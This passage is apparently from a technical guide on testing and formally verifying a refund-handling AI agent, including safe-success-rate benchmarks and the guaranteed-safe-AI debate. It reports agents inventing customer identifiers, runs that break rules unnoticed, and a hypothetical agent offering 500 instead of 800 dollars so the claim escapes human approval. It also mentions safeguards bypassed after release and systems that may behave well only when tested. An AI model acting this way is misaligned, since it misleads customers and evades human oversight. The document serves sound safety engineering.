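Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs, and random testing uncovered 21 more. Ten of the 21 came from comparing the two versions. The others came from testing general properties of the production code, such as whether a policy stays the same after being printed and read back. A disagreement does not always mean that the production code is wrong. In one case the Lean version rejected a valid network address, and in another the two versions measured text length differently, so the team dropped that feature.

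The value of random tests depends on their inputs. A policy generated independently of the data will usually refer to things that do not exist, so it mostly tests the error handling. The Cedar team therefore generates a schema first, then data that fit it, and then policies and requests that use those data. Even so, the paper lists nine bugs that testing missed, either because the triggering input was too rare or because the tests did not cover malformed policies or certain interfaces. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026) cites changes that the team has continued to make to its generators.

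For the refund company, the simple version could be a short function that takes the ledger's contents and a proposed refund and returns "allow" or "refuse". A test program would generate random refund requests without a language model and send each one to both this function and a test copy of the whole system, including the harness, ledger and Cedar policy.

Suppose the program picks whole-dollar amounts from 1 to 10,000, with no approvals or earlier refunds. If someone typed 5000 instead of 500, 45% of the tests would reveal the mistake. If someone typed "less than 500" instead of "at most 500", only a refund of exactly 500 dollars would reveal it, and the program would pick that amount in about one test in 10,000. The program should therefore pick amounts close to the limit much more often. As with the staff's examples, a different person should write the simple function.

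### Turning runs of the model into tests

MongoDB's other experiment in 2020 did the opposite and tested whether the real system could follow the runs in the specification. A MongoDB program merged conflicting edits from mobile devices, and the company was rewriting the server's copy in another programming language. Both versions had to merge edits identically.

An engineer translated the existing code into TLA+, and TLC listed every run in which three devices each make one change to a three-element list. Another program turned these runs into 4,913 tests, which exercised all 86 branches in the relevant code. The handwritten tests had reached 18 branches, and about 8 million random tests had reached 79. TLC also found an endless loop in the existing code. The project took one engineer four weeks. Davis and colleagues attribute its success to the small, self-contained program and to a specification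 that closely followed the code.

The method has since worked on a larger component. MongoDB's *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) describes 87,143 tests generated from a model with two keys and two transactions. Generating and running the tests takes about 40 minutes. They check the interface that the company's transaction protocol relies on, as Schultz and Demirbas explain in *Design and Modular Verification of Distributed Transactions in MongoDB* (2025). Most of the bugs in the verified systems were at boundaries of this kind.

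A team that cannot generate thousands of tests can start by replaying its counterexamples on the running system, as the CCF engineers did with their 34-state run. Zheng and colleagues did the same with the software for agent protocols. The refund company already has two good counterexamples, the split payment and the double refund by two agents.

The repaired design for two agents has only four complete runs, so four tests cover it. After agent A claims the order, agent B can find the claim either before or after A pays. The other two runs are the same with the agents swapped. The test program can force each sequence by making the payment service wait. These tests should stay in the test suite after the repair, because a later change could bring the bug back.

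### What to recheck after a change

Developers merge an average of 16 changes into CCF every week, so nobody could compare its code and specification by hand each time. A refund company will change its system less often, but it should still automate most of the checks:

| What changed | What to run before release |
|---|---|
| Language model or prompt | Tests of rules that software cannot enforce, such as the ban on promising refunds, and measurements of completed tasks and blocked calls |
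| Tool | Tests with wrong details, failures and repeated replies, and a comparison of the old and new input schemas |
| Policy | The solver's comparison of old and new permissions, the staff's examples and a replay of last month's log |
| Specification | The model checker, including the deliberate errors and the claims that ought to fail, and newly generated tests |
| Harness | Saved counterexamples, random comparison with the simple function, and a replay of test runs |
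| Protocol version or SDK | A review of the clauses the rules depend on, a search for formulas that have become vacuous, and all the harness tests |

The proof of the refund rule still holds after a change of language model, but the change can affect how often the agent breaks the rules that only tests cover, or how often it attempts actions that the formal rules block.

Changes to tools can be more dangerous than they look. Suppose the payment tool used to take amounts in cents, so the harness requires approval for refunds above 50,000. If a new version takes dollars, the harness will let the agent refund 50,000 dollars without approval. The input schema may not show the change, since it may still require only a positive number, so the team should also test a small refund and check how much money arrives.

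Repairs need checking too. One fix in CCF passed all the existing and amended tests, but months later a simulation showed that it had broken another property. The engineers wrote a second fix, which they also checked with TLC.

Other companies can change the tools they run even when the refund company has released nothing new. Every day, the harness can compare each server's `tools/list` reply with a saved copy and block any tool whose description or schema has changed until somebody reviews it. That comparison would miss a tool whose behaviour changed but whose description and schema stayed the same, so the company should also run a few test refunds and failed identity checks on a fixed schedule, perhaps weekly. Random tests can run overnight, as Cedar's do every day.

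## What a verified agent system can still get wrong

If the running refund system matches its specification, the agent obeys the rules, but the company still has to measure how often complaints end correctly without a breach.

### The safe success rate

The safe success rate (SSR) is the share of tasks completed both correctly and without breaking a safety property. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, calculate it over n runs:

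```
SSR  =  (1/n) · Σᵢ Rewardᵢ · (1 − Violationᵢ)
```

Rewardᵢ is 1 if run i leaves the database in the right state, and 0 otherwise. Violationᵢ is 1 if the agent breaks at least one rule during that run, and 0 otherwise. Without the second factor, the formula gives the ordinary success rate.

The experiments used 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, worked either alone or with a verifier that could reject an action before it took effect. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, not a formal checker. In one version, the prompt included the company's rules. After three rejections in a row, the harness carried out the last rejected action anyway, though this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier.

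With GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, the verifier stopped 94.1% of the actions that broke a rule. For the version that had the rules, the results per 100 tasks, rounded to whole tasks, were:

| Outcome | Tasks | Reward | Violation | Adds to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed without a violation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Completed with a violation | 21 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Not completed correctly | 78 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

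The success rate was 22%, and the safe success rate was 0.6%. Across the twelve combinations of model, domain and set-up, the safe success rate exceeded 5% only once, at 5.3%.

The main reason was that the models invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task. An audit found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs. A verifier that only reads text has trouble telling whether a customer number came from a tool or from the model's imagination. Sah and colleagues propose that ordinary software should reject any identifier that no earlier tool result contains. The refund company could write a slightly looser version, which also accepts what the customer typed:

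□ ∀x (uses(x) ⇒ ◆supplied(x))

The results do not show that blocking actions made the agents worse at completing tasks safely, as the name "verifier tax" suggests. Without a verifier, GPT-OSS-20B had a safe success rate of zero in both domains, and GLM-4-9B had 0.7% and 2.6%. With the verifier that knew the rules, all four rates were the same or slightly higher. Agents with a verifier did use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The models were also weak. They completed at most 28.7% of tasks, safely or not, and the safe success rate cannot be higher than that.

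The 94% figure needs some caution too, because the paper describes it as a share of actions in one place and a share of runs in another. It is also hard to reconcile with the audit, unless the verifier missed most of the invented identifiers and the figure excludes them.

### Newer agents and other safeguards

Stronger agents complete far more tasks, but many of their successes still break a rule. The last column below follows from the published counts:

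| Study | Agents | Tasks completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, with a verifier | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| *ShellBench* (2026) | Many combinations of model and harness, on everyday tasks | 48.3% | 42.9% |
| *AgentS4D* (2026) | 20 combinations of model and harness, on tasks with built-in risks | 93.7% | 27.5% |
| *OSGuard* (2026) | A computer-use agent, on tasks it could already do, with added hazards | 100% | 62.2% |

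These rates are not comparable, because each benchmark has its own tasks and its own definition of a violation. Every test in *AgentS4D* contains a risk by design, so a company should not expect two-thirds of ordinary runs to be unsafe. The gap between the two columns is more informative. In *ShellBench*, incorrect attempts broke a safety requirement more often than correct ones (23% compared with 11%). In *AgentS4D*, 97% of the unsafe runs still produced what the user had asked for, so a user who looked only at the result would not have noticed a problem.

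Adding a safeguard does not reliably raise the safe success rate. In *OSGuard*, a guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been going well, so the safe success rate stayed at 62.2%. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that the stricter of two gates cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% but cut completed tasks from 25.4% to 18.0%.

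The effect of guardrails on task success depends partly on the job. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses τ²-bench to test guardrails verified in the proof language Lean. They lowered task success by 7.9 percentage points in the retail domain and raised it by about 2.5 points in the airline and telecom domains. The effect also depends on what happens after a refusal. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which applies temporal rules while the model is generating a tool call, so the model produces a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and completed tasks rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. For the refund agent, a refusal that reads "ask a staff member to approve refund 2" is likely to work better than one that reads "denied".

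### How certain these figures are

Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence behind nine main claims about specifying and enforcing rules for agents. They followed PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews. One reviewer searched six databases in May 2026, screened 71 records and kept 38 studies. In September, three of the team screened the results of a repeated search and mostly agreed. They also found eleven suitable studies the review had missed, and three it had included that they all would have left out.

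The ratings use GRADE, a system from medicine. Each claim starts at High and drops one level for each of these problems it has: weak study design, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. The claim about the verifier tax has every problem except conflicting results, so it drops three levels to Very Low, which means the true value is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Six other claims are also rated Very Low, including those about the accuracy of translations into planning languages and the early warnings from ProbGuard.

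Only two claims are rated Moderate: language models write syntactically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time, and none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark from 2024. The benchmark result is weak evidence about current agents. Both claims would drop to Low under GRADE's stricter scale, which normally starts observational studies at that level.

Other measurements of agent safeguards have similar weaknesses. The figures for Progent, Tether and TraceFix each come from a single study by the tool's developers. They are reasonable evidence that the tools help, but a company should not use them in a budget or contract. It can get a better estimate from a few hundred runs of its own agent.

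The grades do not apply to proofs or exhaustive searches. For example, the corrected refund design with two possible refunds has 33 reachable states, and further study will not change that number.

A review can also distort the results it collects. Dantas and colleagues summarize the verifier tax as "Enforcement reduces SSR", but the original results contradict this. They describe blocked agents as trying one fabrication after another, but in the original study more than 95% of rejections were followed by an action the verifier accepted. They also report that ProbGuard kept task completion at 80.4%. In ProbGuard's own results, completion fell from 59.38% to 47.74%, and 80.4% is the second number divided by the first.

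### Words without an agreed test

A perfect safe success rate would still depend on which violations were listed. Some things a company cares about are hard to list, and those that are listed can still be mistranslated into logic.

Harm is the standard example of a property that is hard to specify. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) ask how to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Suppose the refund agent suggests that a customer glue a chair leg instead of returning the chair. Whether this is harmful depends on the glue, the chair and the customer's weight, and people may disagree about whether a bruise counts as harm. Forbidding advice that the agent *believes* to be harmful replaces this problem with another, because nobody can reliably read a language model's beliefs. The designers of FIPA's message language had the same difficulty.

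Fairness has several precise definitions, which can conflict. Suppose Anna paid 400 dollars for a lamp and Ben paid 200 for the same model on sale, and both lamps arrived with the same scratch. If fairness means equal money for equal damage, both should get the same refund, say 100 dollars. If it means an equal share of the price, Anna could get 100 dollars and Ben 50. Logic can express either rule, but somebody at the company has to choose which one to use.

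Fairness is also a property of several runs together. One conversation is enough to show that an ordinary safety property has failed, but nobody can see from Ben's conversation alone that Anna got more for the same scratch. Logicians call a requirement that compares runs a hyperproperty. A monitor that reads one trace at a time cannot check it, so the company would have to compare cases across its records.

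Good judgement is even harder to specify. If a customer returns a coat one day late because they were in hospital, most staff would make an exception. A rule that allows exceptions "for good reasons" gives no test for which reasons are good, and a list of accepted reasons will omit some. The practical answer is to specify who decides. The harness can require a staff member to approve every late return, without defining a good reason.

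### Goals that nobody can list in full

A company can state what it wants from a refund agent in one sentence, but it also has many expectations nobody thinks to mention. Suppose the agent emails a customer to explain a delay and includes the courier driver's private phone number. The email goes to the address on the customer's account, so it satisfies the rule about recipients. If nobody has labelled the number as confidential, the email satisfies the data-flow rules too.

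If a system refuses every action that its rules don't permit, its designers have fewer things to forbid. This works well for tools with a few typed arguments but poorly for emails, because a company that permits emails at all permits an enormous number of different texts.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules about a few properties, like those for refunds, are at level 3. Level 7 is a specification of everything people might want in every situation, which nobody has come close to writing.

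One alternative is to learn the requirements from past decisions. This can save a lot of work, but the same decisions usually fit more than one rule. Suppose every claim the staff approved last year included a photograph and came from someone who had been a customer for at least two years. The records cannot show which of the two mattered. If it was the photograph, an agent that learned the two-year rule would turn away new customers with good evidence. The developers could find out by asking the staff one well-chosen question, but not by collecting more records of the same kind.

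### Events outside the model

The refund specification has no variable for the customer's bank. A customer who paid by card can ask the bank to reverse the charge and also complain to the company. If the bank returns 300 dollars on Monday and the agent refunds 300 on Tuesday, the customer gets the money back twice. `PaidOnce` still holds, because it counts only the company's own payments.

The assumptions about the tools held here and the harness matched its specification, but the specification covers less of the world than the company had in mind. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as the difference between a system's outputs and their outcomes. The output is one refund, which the company can check from its own log. The outcome is how much money the customer ends up with, and reasoning about that requires a specification that includes a model of the bank.

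Adding the bank to the model is easy once somebody has thought of it. The specifier adds an action `Reverse(o)` that may happen at any time, and the model checker quickly finds the double repayment. It is harder to know when to stop adding to the model, because the next gap might involve gift cards, exchange rates or a customer's death before the refund arrives.

A team could try to estimate how often its model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this is about 90% over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps it is 37%, as in the calculation Garman used to introduce Greenlight. But few teams would have a good way to measure ε.

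### Obeying the rules and defeating their purpose

The approval rule exists so that a person looks at large claims. Suppose the company starts to judge its agent by how quickly it closes complaints. A customer has a valid claim for 800 dollars, which would take two days to approve. The agent offers 500 dollars, which needs no approval, the customer accepts, and the complaint closes in four minutes. The agent has broken no rule, but no person has looked at the claim, and the customer has received 300 dollars less than they were owed.

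This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute for a vague term may agree with people's judgement in normal situations but differ from it when a system optimises for the substitute. A more capable agent is better at finding cases where the two differ, so a rule that was good enough for last year's model may not be for the next one.

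Dantas and colleagues also attribute the verifier tax to Goodhart's law. That seems doubtful, because the study used existing models without training them against the verifier, and the agents also invented identifiers when there was no verifier. The law is a more serious concern when a company uses scores on its own checks to train an agent or choose between agents.

The refund company can add a rule that the first offer must equal the documented claim, but the agent might then persuade customers to document less. At some point, watching the results takes less work than adding rules. If the number of settlements at exactly 500 dollars jumps after the company deploys a new model, somebody should read a few of those conversations.

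### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about how much of this a more ambitious use of formal methods could overcome. Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", in which a powerful AI system may act only with a quantitative guarantee from three components:

| Component | What it does | Top of the paper's scale | In the refund system |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how actions affect the world | No model needed, because the guarantee holds in every possible world | A few variables about identity, approvals and payments |
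| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | Everything that people might want | Hand-written rules about refunds, emails and data |
| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model | A proof that people can read and check | A short induction |

The paper's case starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also cannot rule out that a system behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested. The paper draws an analogy with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later reduced failures to below 0.4% per decade. The analogy supports using mathematical models, but it supports using proofs less clearly, since bridge engineers also depend on safety margins and inspections.

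Andrew Dickson (not the analyst who commented on Greenlight) objected in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. The engineers of the Mars rover Perseverance verified its landing software, but this did not guarantee a successful landing, or even that the computer would keep running if a transistor failed. He argued that models of people and living things would be far cruder than models of a computer, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to use precise models. He also doubted that AI would help with the modelling before the dangers arrived.

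Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agreed that the guarantees are about a model, but argued that the model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving its exact value. Formal-methods researchers call a model a sound overapproximation if it includes everything that can really happen, and probably more. Such a model does not need complete starting conditions. The system can also check observations against the model and switch to a simpler, trusted controller if they contradict it.

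The refund specification already contains an overapproximation of this kind, because it lets the language model request any refund at any moment. But the more behavior a specification allows, the fewer useful properties hold in it. If customers and the agent may write anything, the company can prove that unapproved refunds stay below the limit, but not that customers understand what the agent tells them.

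The argument about viruses involves the same trade-off. Dickson held that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann replied that showing that none of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell is enough to guarantee that it cannot infect people. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that even such biological models are far beyond current science, partly because nobody knows what much of human RNA does.

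The two sides are closer on other applications. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots, because language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would write a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI does not exploit it. This is probably the hardest question for the proposal, since the post lists manipulating people among the dangers that call for such an approach. The post's answer is to keep the AI contained, so that people see only outputs that have passed the verifier. This could work for a plan to balance a power grid, but hardly for a customer-service agent, whose job is to talk to people.

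### What has happened since

Dickson's doubts about AI assistance look weaker for proofs than they did in 2024, now that AI systems prove properties of code in bulk. They hold up better for specifications and models of the world, where AI systems have no proof checker to detect their errors.

The main attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set up and the British research agency ARIA funds. The programme dropped its plan to train specialised AI models because general ones had improved faster than expected, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and similar infrastructure.

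In the second version of the programme's plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, and has moved £18 million from training models to building tools. It still aims to model physical systems, but its initial focus is cybersecurity.

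This brings the programme closer to what its critics considered feasible, although it attributes the change to the pace of AI and the state of politics, not to their objections. Ammann also expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People will have to audit those parts, and the programme is funding tools that show them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

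### Guarantees around a model and guarantees about it

All the proofs about the refund agent concern the software around the language model and assume nothing about the model itself. They don't guarantee, for instance, that the model will always read order numbers correctly or tell customers the truth.

Guarantees that an agent won't take forbidden actions can be very strong. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the model writes small Scala programs, and a compiler rejects any that would use a capability in a forbidden way. In tests of two models on AgentDojo, only one of 1,926 attacks succeeded. But the compiler does not ensure that the programs it accepts do what the user asked. The agents completed between 40% and 69% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model and the domain.

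Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system when a component is hard to specify. Nobody can write a formula for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but engineers can specify that a car keeps its distance from obstacles. Likewise, the refund company cannot specify what a damaged lamp looks like in a photograph, but it can limit how much it refunds on the basis of photographs alone.

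Guarantees about the model are limited in principle as well as in practice. Panigrahy and Sharan prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that, under strict definitions, no AI system, even one that may decline to answer, can combine three properties: it never makes a false claim, people may assume that it never does, and it always does at least as well as a human.

The conflict appears in a program that queries the AI about whether the program itself will ever stop. The program runs forever if the AI answers "yes" and stops if the AI answers "no" or declines to answer. Either answer would be false, so an accurate AI has to decline, and the program then stops. A person who trusts the AI to be accurate can work this out and correctly answer "yes", which the AI could not do.

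The result rules out a perfect guarantee over all possible questions, but it does not show that a model must make mistakes about refunds, where such puzzles do not come up. The obstacle with refunds is that nobody has a precise description of a correct answer to every customer. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that the deadline for returns has passed, and the customer gives up, the harness records no payment and no violation. The company will find that mistake only if someone checks the conversation against the order.
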